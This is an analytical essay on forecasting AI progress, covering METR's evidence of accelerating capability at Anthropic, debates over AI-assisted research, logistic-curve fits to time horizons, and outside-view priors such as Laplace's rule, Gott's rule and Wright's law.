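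The first three measures showed clear acceleration. Two straight lines predicted them best, one for reasoning models and one for other models, with the reasoning line two to three times as steep. But some smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the test can't show whether progress sped up once or is still speeding up. On WeirdML, a single straight line worked best. The benchmark's unusual test conditions may explain this, but it also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which may be too little to detect a modest acceleration.

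All three of the accelerating measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning should help most. But AI help with research should speed up progress on many kinds of task, including ones no laboratory is training for. The WeirdML result therefore counts slightly in nostalgebraist's favour, although Epoch AI finished the test before most of the period METR studied.

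Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI is another way to tell the explanations apart. OpenAI has its own capable coding agents, so if AI help caused Anthropic's break, OpenAI should have sped up again at about the same time. The table uses Epoch AI's public scores.

| Developer | From | To | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o1-preview, September 2024 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 16 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5, August 2025 | GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | 12 |
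| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus, February 2024 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | 13 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 22 |

OpenAI's scores show no second acceleration. These figures are rough because each depends on just two models. For example, ending Anthropic's second period with Claude Opus 5 in July would give 18 points a year instead of 22. The table also stops before GPT-6. Cotra and Denain found that OpenAI's pretraining loss did start falling much faster in early 2026, so some of its progress may not show up in benchmark scores yet.

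The same pattern could explain why METR's estimate drops to 1.4 when it includes every developer. The baseline runs from March 2024 to October 2025, and OpenAI was already moving at its faster pace for most of that time. A group that includes OpenAI will therefore show a smaller change afterwards than Anthropic alone.

nostalgebraist's explanation has a weak point in its timing. Anthropic released a model that could reason at length, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, and it scored 7.5 points higher than the company's best model of four months earlier. So reasoning training reached Anthropic well before the break. What arrived in late 2025 would have to be reasoning training on a much larger scale. That could have happened without total training compute growing any faster, if the company moved chips from pretraining to reinforcement learning, so METR's finding about compute doesn't rule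 it out.

METR had access to internal figures on pretraining, reinforcement learning and the compute used for each. Those are the right figures for deciding between the two explanations, and METR still favored AI help. Its conclusion deserves some weight, even though nobody else can inspect the evidence. A reasonable guess, and roughly METR's own view, is that reinforcement learning started the break and AI help has accounted for a growing share of the extra speed since then. But that share could easily be half instead of 80%.

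Whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold also depends on which explanation is right. If its present pace comes mostly from reinforcement learning, that pace is the fastest sustained rate without much help from AI, and "dramatic acceleration" would mean doubling it again.

### Do researchers get more done?

If AI is behind the faster progress, the people who use it should be much more productive. But in a controlled experiment in early 2025, METR found that software developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. METR (2026) believes that AI probably helps developers more now, but its follow-up experiment couldn't show by how much. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who took part, and it couldn't reliably measure time for developers who ran several AI agents at once.

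Surveys give larger numbers. In one that METR (2026) published in May, respondents thought AI tools had multiplied the value of their work by 2 as of March 2026. Looking back, they put the figure for March 2025 at 1.3, but METR's experiment from about that time found that AI was slowing developers to 84% of their normal speed. If people overestimate by the same proportion now, the real figure for March 2026 would be about 1.3 instead of 2. This correction is crude because the two studies involved different people and the value of work isn't the same as its speed.

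Anthropic reports that each contributor to its code merged eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as contributors did between 2021 and 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures quantity and not quality. Kwa (2026) argues that even so, AI agents must have more than doubled each researcher's total output, if a line of code is worth as much as it used to be.

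In a simple model, a researcher's output depends on coding and on everything else, such as thinking and meetings, and coding counts for a third of the total. If researchers produce eight times as much code and the same amount of everything else, their output grows by a factor of 8<sup>1/3</sup>, which is 2. The model's weak point is its assumption that the extra code is as valuable as the rest. AI agents tend to write long code, and they make it easy to write code nobody would have bothered with otherwise. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the conclusion.

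In the spring, Anthropic's technical staff estimated an even higher productivity gain, of fourfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this means Anthropic would be indifferent between keeping its AI tools and losing them but having every technical employee work four times as fast, in meetings as well as in coding. Redwood, an AI safety group, considered that very unlikely.

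Even a real fourfold gain in labour may not double the pace of progress. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, compares this to the Manhattan Project, where physicists who thought twice as fast would not have built a bomb in half the time because they would still have needed the uranium. On Cotra's assumptions, four times the labour would make overall progress only about 1.5 times as fast, and doubling the pace would take about ten times the labour.

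So even the staff's estimate, which is probably too high, is too low to support METR's. AI help may have grown a lot between the survey in spring and the end of METR's visit in October, since Anthropic released several much better models during that time. Labour may also matter more than Cotra assumes, or AI may have caused less of the acceleration than METR thinks. A speed-up of around 1.5 from AI would fit most of the evidence, including METR's wide range, without requiring anybody's work to go ten times as fast.

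### Can AI do the research itself?

Productivity figures measure AI and people working together. AI's ability to do research on its own is a better guide to what happens if people become the bottleneck. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI at Anthropic couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers there saw "signs of life".

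An AI agent that scores well on a coding benchmark may still need human feedback before its work is usable. In a March 2026 entry in its *Notes*, METR found that the people who maintain software projects would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed the automatic tests in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified.

The companies' records of their own AI use also suggest that people still have to coordinate the work. Naam compares the horizon that benchmark scores implied for frontier models in September, 26.7 hours at 80% reliability, with OpenAI's and Google's internal measurements on real research tasks. The ratios he gives imply a horizon of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. An AI that can be trusted with only ten minutes of real research at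 a time can still help a lot, because a researcher can give it hundreds of such tasks a day. But someone has to choose the tasks and notice when one goes wrong.

Naam discusses the objection that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two. Anthropic's redactions make this hard to judge, and benchmarks won't settle it because they are running out of hard questions. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that public models are quickly getting better at skills that matter for AI research, and that these skills are becoming harder to measure.

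Researchers can avoid some of these problems by counting discoveries instead of testing models. METR's *Notes* include two attempts at this. In April 2026, METR classified human and AI contributions to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. In August, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms for signs that language models had sped up discovery.

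Nobody can redact a public record or train a model to score well on it, and a discovery counts whether a person, an AI or both together made it. But discoveries arrive slowly, so a change in their rate takes time to show up. The August study came before the autumn's famous results, including the one on the Riemann hypothesis. Those results leave no doubt that AI has sped up discovery in mathematics, but proving theorems faster does little by itself to make the next model better. The speedrun is closer to the work of improving models, although its scale is too small to show improvements that need a large training run.

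### Three links in the loop

Even if AI has made research at Anthropic much faster, whether it will keep speeding research up is a separate question. Davidson distinguishes the two after reading METR's report. He now expects AI to automate AI research sooner, because it is already better at the work than he had realised and is improving faster. His view on whether automation would then set off an explosion has changed less.

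He breaks the feedback loop into three links. A more capable model supplies more research labour, more labour produces more research effort (which also depends on compute for experiments), and more effort leads to a more capable model. For progress to keep speeding up on a fixed stock of chips, each improvement in the model has to lead, through all three links, to a larger one.

In the growth model from earlier, suppose that each doubling of software efficiency makes ideas so much harder to find that researchers need twice the effort to keep up the pace. The pace then holds only if each doubling of efficiency at least doubles the effort available.

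| Labour after one doubling of efficiency | How labour translates into effort | Research effort | Time for the next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | Square root | 2 times | Same |
| 8 times | Square root | 2.8 times | 0.7 times as long |
| 8 times | Fourth root | 1.7 times | 1.2 times as long |

In the last row, AI supplies labour just as generously as in the row above, but experiments matter more, and progress slows down. (These numbers are invented. Nobody has measured all three links.)

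Davidson thinks the link from AI capability to research labour is much stronger than he used to think. Moderate gains on the capability index seem to have produced large gains in useful research work. Anthropic's count of its code also supports this view, though it overstates the gain. METR's finding about the most important parts of model training is a reason for caution, because if AI remains unable to do those parts without people, labour will stop growing once AI has taken over everything else.

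Davidson argues that the past year rules out the view that extra labour is nearly useless without more compute for experiments, because the pace of progress doubled when labour grew much faster and compute didn't. The arithmetic supports his argument if METR's figure is right and AI caused most of the speed-up. Doubling the pace of overall progress would require better methods to arrive about three times as fast, which even infinite labour couldn't achieve if the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute were 0.5.

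The argument is fragile, though. If progress sped up by a factor of 1.4, as METR found across all developers, methods need to arrive only 1.8 times as fast, which is possible with an elasticity of 0.5 and nine times the labour. The argument also assumes that Anthropic's researchers didn't get a larger share of the company's chips. Anthropic dropped a check on how it divides compute between capabilities and safety, which would have helped test that assumption. Davidson thinks the most plausible bottleneck is one that starts to limit progress only later, and evidence from the past year can't rule that out. For these reasons he considers this link only somewhat stronger than before.

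Some of the recent speed-up came from progress getting easier, most obviously when reinforcement learning offered large gains for little work. Davidson takes this as evidence that a given amount of effort produces slightly more capability than he thought. He adds that anyone who doubts AI's role in the speed-up should instead raise their estimate of how much capability effort produces, because something must have made progress faster.

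That doesn't quite follow if nostalgebraist is right. Large-scale reinforcement learning was one discovery, and companies can adopt it only once. It is good evidence that discoveries of that size exist, but we can't infer much from it about how much progress the next doubling of effort will produce. If the easy gains from it are now running out, this link could even be weaker in 2027 than it was in 2025.

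There is good evidence that AI supplies a lot of research labour, and fairly good evidence that this labour makes models improve faster. The evidence isn't strong enough to show that the speed-up compounds. Davidson thinks it "could go either way" and is less confident of an explosion than the AI Futures Project.

Anthropic's index score has been rising by about 29 points a year, and its scores over the next year should help explain the break. If the break came from the late arrival of reinforcement learning, that rate should hold steady or fall. If AI's help with research is compounding, the rate should increase without faster growth in compute, and progress at OpenAI and Google should speed up too.

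A loop that doesn't compound could still matter a great deal. Davidson expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times as fast, even if it never accelerates after that. The frontier would then gain 28 to 42 points a year instead of the current 14. The industry took more than three years to gain the 36 points between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5.

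## Can the early part of a growth curve show where it will end?

AI can't keep improving at its current pace forever. People often say that every exponential becomes an S-curve, meaning that growth starts out exponential, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. This is usually true, because growth tends to use up whatever feeds it, though some booms end in a crash instead. But the saying can't tell us when growth will level off, because it would be right whether that happened next month or in twenty years.

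The first few weeks of case counts in an epidemic can look much the same in a town of 10,000 people as in a city of a million. Epidemiologists can still estimate where the curve will end, because they can find out how many people live there and how many are immune. Nobody can look up equivalent numbers for AI, so some forecasters have tried to estimate the limit from the shape of the curve so far.

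### Ceiling and midpoint

The logistic curve is the standard S-curve:

h(t) = K / (1 + e<sup>−r(t − m)</sup>)

Here h is the quantity that grows, K is its ceiling, r is its initial growth rate, and m is the midpoint, the date at which h reaches half of K. Long before the midpoint, the exponential term in the denominator is so large that the 1 hardly matters, so:

h(t) ≈ K e<sup>−rm</sup> × e<sup>rt</sup>

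A forecaster with only early data can measure the growth rate r from how steeply the curve rises, and K e<sup>−rm</sup> from its height. The second number combines the ceiling K and the midpoint m, so a higher ceiling with a later midpoint can give the same value. If the ceiling is ten times higher, the midpoint has to be later by (ln 10)/r, or about 3.3 doubling times. With a doubling time of seven months, that is only about 23 months.

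For example, suppose a pure exponential with that doubling time reaches one hour today. The table compares it with two logistic curves that start out the same.

| | Ceiling of 20 hours | Ceiling of 200 hours | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year ago | 18.0 minutes | 18.3 minutes | 18.3 minutes |
| Today | 57 minutes | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |
| In two years | 7 hours | 10 hours | 11 hours |
| In four years | 17 hours | 73 hours | 116 hours |
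| In six years | 20 hours | 172 hours | 1,248 hours |

Today the curves are within three minutes of each other, and six years from now the highest is more than 60 times the lowest.

The gap between a logistic curve and its exponential follows a simple rule. If E is the exponential K e<sup>r(t − m)</sup>, then h = E/(1 + E/K), which rearranges to:

1 − h/E = h/K

The logistic is below the exponential by exactly the fraction of the ceiling it has reached, so at 5% of the ceiling it is 5% lower. Its growth rate falls by the same fraction, which makes the doubling time longer.

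| Share of ceiling reached | Gap below the exponential | Doubling time, if it began at 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 7.4 months |
| 20% | 20% | 8.8 months |
| 50% | 50% | 14 months |
| 80% | 80% | 35 months |

METR's time horizons, which measure the length of task a model completes half the time, are usually uncertain by about a factor of two in each direction. A logistic curve falls to half the value of the exponential it first followed only at its midpoint, when one doubling is left before the ceiling. Forecasters can detect smaller gaps by comparing many models, since some errors affect all of them equally and leave the trend unchanged, but a 5% gap between the two curves is still far too small to see.

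METR gives the same reason for not fitting a logistic to its data. When only the left side of the curve is available, small differences in the measurements lead to "wildly different asymptotes", or ceilings. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical analysis of the 2026 data, tried four reasonable models of the trend. The models fitted the past about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

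### What has happened to the time horizon

METR originally estimated in March 2025 that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By that August the trend looked faster. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt put the doubling time at around 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

METR then revised its test, increasing the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31 (METR, *Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). Faisal reports the latest estimate, from a November update with much longer tasks.

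| Date of estimate | Models covered | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | about 7 months |
| January 2026 | 2019 to 2025 | 6.4 months |
| January 2026 | 2023 to 2025 | 4.3 months |
| January 2026 | 2024 to 2025 | 2.9 months |
| November 2026 | recent models | 3.6 months |

Some of the change comes from METR's switch to new tasks. The doubling time since 2023 was 4.3 months on the new tasks, compared with 5.4 months on the old ones. The new tasks lowered METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. People had also timed only five of the 31 longest tasks, and METR estimated how long the others would take them.

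Even on the old tasks, though, the recent trend was faster than the long-run trend. The doubling time on a logistic curve can only get longer, so no single logistic curve describes the whole record.

Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are nearly all equally hard for AI. If so, a model family's horizon would rise quickly through that range and then more slowly, even if its ability improved steadily. On METR's revised figures, the horizon rose from 3.6 minutes for a GPT-4 version in November 2023 to 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, doubling every 3.8 months. It then rose to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, doubling every 3.7 months. The horizon didn't slow down, so if Fithian is right about the difficulty of the tasks, the models' underlying ability was probably improving faster in the later period.

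The most recent time horizons are the least certain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By November, GPT-6 Astra had reached a horizon of about a work week, but most of the human completion times in the new set of tasks are estimates.

### The sigmoid that put the turning point in the past

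In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that the same data could support a plateau. They fitted a logistic curve, or sigmoid, to METR's horizons for 15 leading models. The best fit put the curve's midpoint at 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper came out.

A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint. METR's original figures were 94 minutes for o3, released that April, and 109 minutes for Grok 4, released that July. The fit therefore implies that horizons would level off at about double these figures, or roughly three to four hours.

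Claude Opus 4.5 had already exceeded the implied ceiling. METR published the model's horizon of nearly five hours in December 2025, but the paper's data ended with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, from November. The Opus 4.5 result alone wasn't decisive, because its confidence interval extended below two hours. But even the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6, released in February, was above the ceiling, and GPT-6 Astra's horizon is at least ten times the ceiling. METR's change of tasks raised some estimates, but by far less than tenfold.

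The fitting method helps explain the miss. Ge and colleagues chose the curve that minimised the squared error in the horizon itself, whereas METR minimises the error in its logarithm. A curve that gives GPT-4 a horizon of 10.8 minutes instead of 5.4 is wrong by a factor of two but adds only 29 to the squared error, while missing the 173 minutes of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by 10% adds about 300. The fit therefore depends mostly on the last few models, and the curve can fit poorly to the years of steady doubling before them. Those few models showed slightly slower growth, but the differences were much smaller than the uncertainty in each measurement.

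Whether a growth curve has a turning point also depends on the scale of the axis. A logistic curve on an ordinary axis gets steeper until its midpoint and flatter afterwards, but on a logarithmic axis it gets flatter from the beginning, so it has no turning point.

The paper also contains a more careful model, which separates what a model learns in ordinary training from what it gains by learning to reason:

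horizon = γ<sub>1</sub> × base × (1 + γ<sub>2</sub> × reasoning)

Base ability and reasoning ability each follow a logistic curve over release date, and the two γs set how much each contributes. Ge and colleagues estimated that base ability passed the midpoint of its curve in November 2024 and that reasoning would pass its midpoint in June 2026. Their model stayed close to METR's exponential curve until about July 2026 and then flattened.

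That prediction has also done badly. Starting from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon and doubling every seven months, the horizon would have reached about six hours by July. The reasoning part can at most double after its midpoint. METR instead found a horizon of about 40 hours in November and no break in the trend.

Ge and colleagues wrote that continued exponential growth was plausible and that they wanted to show how fragile the existing forecasts were. They did not present either curve as a firm forecast. They were right that the data alone couldn't rule out a plateau. But they gave their later conference version a much more confident title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

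They also wrote that progress would plateau unless there was another breakthrough. That exception makes the prediction hard to test, because someone could credit any continued growth to a breakthrough after the fact. To make it testable, forecasters would have to say in advance what counts as a breakthrough and how much growth they expect without one.

### If nobody understands the process

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares the sigmoid fit to official solar power forecasts, which repeatedly predicted that installations were about to level off while they kept growing. The essay recommends modeling the causes of growth where possible and otherwise using Lindy's law, the rule that a process of unknown duration will probably last about as long again as it already has.

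In the version the essay uses, a trend that has lasted *a* years has this chance of lasting another *s*:

probability = a / (a + s)

Counted from 2019, the trend in AI is about seven years old, and the rule gives it a 22% chance of ending within two years and a 64% chance of lasting another four. The trend since the first reasoning models is only a little over two years old, so the rule gives it a 36% chance of lasting another four. The rule doesn't determine which start date to use. It also treats any change in the trend as its end, including a speed-up, so these aren't simply the odds of a plateau.

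I'd treat it as a check on overconfidence rather than as a forecast.

 

### One S-curve after another

A field can keep growing steadily even if every method in it levels off. Suppose three methods have ceilings of 1, 10 and 100 hours. Each doubles every three months at first, and their midpoints are two years apart.

| Month | Method A | Method B | Method C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 hours | 0.04 hours | 0.002 hours | 0.5 hours |
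| 12 | 0.9 hours | 0.6 hours | 0.02 hours | 1.6 hours |
| 24 | 1.0 hours | 5.0 hours | 0.4 hours | 6.4 hours |
| 36 | 1.0 hours | 9.4 hours | 5.9 hours | 16 hours |
| 48 | 1.0 hours | 10 hours | 50 hours | 61 hours |
| 60 | 1.0 hours | 10 hours | 94 hours | 105 hours |

Over the first four years, the total doubles about every seven months. A forecaster who studied only method B in month 36 would correctly conclude that it was nearly exhausted, but the total nearly quadruples over the next year. Someone who extended the trend past month 48 would be wrong, however, because there is no method D.

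The record for the fastest aircraft followed this pattern. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes three or four generations of engine, each improving until it neared its limits and a better one replaced it. The record then stopped rising at about 3,500 kilometres an hour, partly because nobody wanted to pay for the next generation.

In AI, reasoning training looks like a new curve that began as an older one was flattening. This fits Epoch AI's finding that reasoning models improve along a steeper line. Ge and colleagues expect such methods to multiply each other's effects instead of adding to them. They proved that a product of logistic curves also levels off once the last one has passed its midpoint. If three components each double every 12 months, their product doubles every four months. If one component stops improving, the product doubles every six months, and if a second stops, it doubles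 every 12 months.

With a fixed set of components, growth can therefore only slow down. The time horizon's growth sped up. If this account is right, new components have been arriving faster than old ones have run out.

### When the test levels off instead

A benchmark scored out of 100% produces an S-curve even if ability never stops rising. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench. A much better successor could gain at most two points on the first, a tenth of a point on the second and nothing on the third. Mistakes in a test can also make scores level off below 100%. If 3% of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that gets every question right will score 97%.

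The time horizon has no maximum, but METR can measure it only with the tasks it has. When a model succeeds at nearly all of them, its success rate would fall to 50% only on tasks longer than these, and the estimate depends on a few failures. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

The same problem arose with a different set of tasks, which models must answer without writing out their reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* can only place the model's horizon on these tasks between eight minutes and an hour, because the model solved nearly all of them. The test's creators had predicted from data up to April 2026 that horizons would pass seven minutes by 2028. So ability was rising faster than they had expected, while the test was becoming too easy to measure it precisely.

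### What a real ceiling would look like

The most direct sign of an approaching ceiling would be a doubling time that kept getting longer, across several models and on tests with plenty of unsolved tasks. On a logistic curve, the percentage growth rate falls in a straight line as the level rises, so a forecaster can estimate the ceiling by extending that line to the level where growth reaches zero.

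Suppose the doubling time is four months when the horizon is 10 hours and five months when it is 40 hours. The growth rate has fallen by a fifth, which implies a ceiling of 160 hours. But if the second doubling time is really 4.5 months, the ceiling is 280 hours, and if it is six months, 100 hours. METR's estimates of the doubling time are uncertain by at least that much, so the method needs a clear and lasting slowdown to be useful.

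By then the midpoint may be close. If the doubling time starts at four months, it has lengthened to only five when the curve reaches 20% of its ceiling, and the midpoint is eight months away.

Forecasters would also need to know whether spending and compute were still growing as before. If progress slowed despite that growth, the methods would seem to be nearing their limits. Otherwise, the slowdown might only mean that developers had less to spend. A slowdown at every large developer would be stronger evidence than one at a single company, which might have chosen the wrong approach. Another sign of a limit would be solvable tasks on which failure rates stopped falling from one model to the next, even when developers trained on similar tasks and gave the models more time.

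The time horizon shows no such slowdown so far. If its growth is logistic and its doubling time has lengthened by less than a quarter, it is still below 20% of its ceiling. With GPT-6 Astra at about 40 hours, the ceiling would then be above 200 hours, or five working weeks. Early data can support a lower bound like this, but not an upper bound. Even the lower bound fails if growth stops abruptly, for example because a war cuts off the supply of chips.

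It also applies only to the kind of work METR's main tasks measure. The evidence on messier work is mixed. Naam found that OpenAI's in-house horizon has grown slowly in recent months, as it would if it were nearing a ceiling. But on METR's test of designing new AI evaluations, every model was "clearly below the bar" a year ago, and Faisal reports that METR now rates Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar".

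## What the histories of other technologies can and cannot tell

AI's record is too short to show where progress will end, but other technologies have longer ones. Some have kept improving for many decades, and others stopped improving long ago. A forecaster who takes the outside view starts with how those technologies turned out, then considers the details of AI.

### Why forecasters trust the outside view

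In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman put together a team to write a high-school textbook on judgment and decision-making for Israel's education ministry. After about a year, he asked everyone to write down how long the draft would take. The guesses centred on two years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how similar teams had done. Fox said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He rated Kahneman's team slightly below average. The team finished the book eight years later, and the ministry never used it.

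Fox had known about the other teams all along, yet his own guess had been as optimistic as everyone else's. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, Kahneman explains that the team had extrapolated from its first chapters, which were the easiest, and had not allowed for divorces, illnesses and trouble with bureaucracies. The other teams' completion times already included such delays. Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's figures a fluke and claims only that an outside view generally gives a rough idea of the answer if the forecaster chooses the reference class properly. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), he and Dan Lovallo argued that people tend to treat their own problem as unique and so neglect the statistics of the past.

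Better evidence comes from forecasting tournaments that American intelligence agencies paid for, many of which the psychologist Philip Tetlock helped to run. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, forecasters who reported using comparison classes (another name for reference classes) tended to be more accurate. Because people often misremember how they reached a judgment, Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, trained a program to recognise comparison classes in the reasons forecasters wrote down at the time. When asked whether North Korea would launch a missile that summer, one forecaster speculated about its leader's need for attention. Another looked up the date of the last launch, which is the kind of reasoning the best forecasters wrote down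 more often.

That is a correlation, and good forecasters may do many other things well. But in an experiment, a training course that began with comparison classes also improved accuracy, so using them probably helps.

These tournaments are not much like AI forecasting. Their questions ran from several weeks to about a year, and only 15 of the 399 in a 2019 tournament were about technology, including one on whether two Italian telecoms companies would announce a deal. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues warn in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) that skill at short-term, well-defined questions may not carry over to long-term, vague ones. Language models largely drafted this RAND report under human direction.

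### How little the passing years show

The simplest outside view of AI is based only on how long people have tried to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) without fully succeeding. AGI here means software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person and at no greater cost.

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for such cases. It begins by treating every possible success rate as equally likely. After *n* attempts that all failed:

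chance that the next attempt succeeds = 1 / (n + 2)

Researchers founded the field of AI in 1956. If each year since then counts as a failed attempt, *n* is 70 and the chance of AGI next year is 1/72, or 1.4%. But it is also reasonable to start counting in 2012, when a neural network won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin and set off the present boom. Then *n* is 14 and the chance is 1/16, or 6.3%. The chance over the next ten years is 12% counting from 1956 and 40% counting from 2012.

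The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a rule for predicting how long something will last from its age alone. It has the same formula as Lindy's law. A randomly chosen moment in a thing's life has a 95% chance of falling in the middle 95% of that life. At the start of that middle part, the future is 39 times as long as the past, and at the end it is 1/39 as long. For a trend that has lasted 14 years, the rule therefore gives 95% confidence that it will last between four months and 546 years more.

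Gott thought of the argument at the Berlin Wall in 1969, as the physicist Carlton Caves recounts in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000). The wall was eight years old, and Gott gave it a 50% chance of lasting another 2⅔ to 24 years. It fell 20 years later.

Caves (2008), revisiting Gott's rule, accepts that half of all things in progress are in the first half of their lives. But he argues that once an observer knows a thing's age, the forecast should depend on how long things of that kind usually last. Gott's rule gives a 14-year-old an even chance of dying before 28, which is far too high given what we know about how long people live. Caves concludes that the rule is suitable only when a process has no identifiable time scale.

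AI's growth faces several limits, including how much money there is to spend. If the four biggest builders of data centres kept raising their spending 1.8-fold a year, their spending would exceed the output of the whole world by about 2036. Gott's rule still gives a 14-year-old trend a 58% chance of lasting until then, because it uses only the trend's age and ignores such limits.

### Semi-informative priors

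Laplace's rule also makes AGI look far too easy at the start. In 1956 it would have given a 50% chance of success in the first year and a 91% chance within ten years. If each month counted as an attempt, instead of each year, the ten-year figure would have been 99%.

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, replaced the 50% with a figure based on other hard projects. If the first year's chance is 1/N, the usual form of his rule gives:

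chance in the next year, after n failures = 1 / (N + n)

This also means there is an even chance of success within the first N − 1 years. To choose N, Davidson considered several reference classes, including ambitious technologies that a scientific field was deliberately trying to build. The 11 successes he listed in that class took a median of 75 years. Another class was inventions that transform work and society, which come less often than once a century. He put the first year's chance between 1/1,000 and 1/100, with a central estimate of 1/300, and described all the arguments behind these figures as fairly weak.

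The table applies his formula to the end of 2026, alongside Laplace's rule, which is the case N = 2.

| First year's chance | Counting from | Chance in the next year | Chance by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1956 | 1.4% | 12% |
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 2012 | 6.3% | 40% |
| 1/100 | 1956 | 0.6% | 5.6% |
| 1/100 | 2012 | 0.9% | 8.1% |
| 1/300 | 1956 | 0.27% | 2.6% |
| 1/300 | 2012 | 0.32% | 3.1% |

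With Davidson's numbers, the starting date and the record of failure hardly matter. Seventy years without AGI lower the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/370, so the answer depends almost entirely on the choice of N.

Davidson also measured attempts to build AGI by effort instead of calendar years. In 2021, his central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 was 4% if he counted each calendar year as an attempt, 8% if he measured attempts by the total work of AI researchers, and 15% if he measured them by the compute used to train AI systems. Research and compute were growing fast, so the next 15 years would contain many more attempts by these two measures than a typical earlier 15-year period. He combined the methods with weights he chose by intuition and got about 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

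A reader of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, an explanation of the method, objected that a "first trial" makes no sense for AGI, let alone one with a sensible probability. Davidson replies to this kind of criticism that his framework spreads probability over how much effort AGI might take, and doesn't need research to be a series of separate attempts that each have some chance of success. He accepts a more serious limitation, which is that the method deliberately ignores how capable AI has already become, so it would give the same answer today even if the best language model could barely write a sentence.

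### How reliable are technology trends?

Records of cost contain more information than a count of years. Two old rules describe how costs fall:

Moore's law: cost = B × e<sup>−mt</sup>

Wright's law: cost = B × x<sup>−w</sup>

In the generalised Moore's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each year (*t*). In Wright's law, which an aircraft engineer proposed in 1936, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever made (*x*) doubles. The constants *B*, *m* and *w* differ from one technology to another.

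In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested these and other rules on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. For each past year, they fitted the rules only to earlier data and compared the forecasts with what happened next. Wright's law made the most accurate forecasts, with Moore's law close behind.

The two rules did about equally well because production usually grows exponentially too. For example, if the total ever made doubles every two years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, the cost also falls by 20% every two years, so both rules fit perfectly.

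The two rules give different forecasts once production stops growing. Under Moore's law, the cost keeps falling by 20% every two years. Under Wright's law, the next 20% cut takes 2.9 years, the one after that 5.8 and the next 11.5, because at a steady output each doubling of total production takes twice as long as the last. Forecasters face the same choice between rules when they ask what would happen to AI if spending levelled off. The 62 records are little help in choosing, since production rarely fell much in any of them.

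A forecaster also should not feel reassured when the two rules agree. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the rules' forecasts usually miss in the same direction and by similar amounts.

A trend can also last because people use it as a target. Sarma and colleagues quote Gordon Moore's remark that his law had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

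Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how wrong a trend forecast is likely to be. In their basic model, the logarithm of cost changes each year by an average amount plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. If a forecaster estimates the average from *m* past yearly changes and predicts τ years ahead, the variance of the error is:

variance = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

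K is the typical size of one year's shock. The τ term comes from future shocks, which nobody can foresee however long the record is. The τ²/m term comes from misjudging the average rate, a mistake that grows with every year of the forecast. For a forecast ten years ahead, in units of K²:

| | 5 past changes | 50 past changes |
|---|---|---|
| Future shocks | 10 | 10 |
| Misjudged rate | 20 | 2 |
| Total variance | 30 | 12 |

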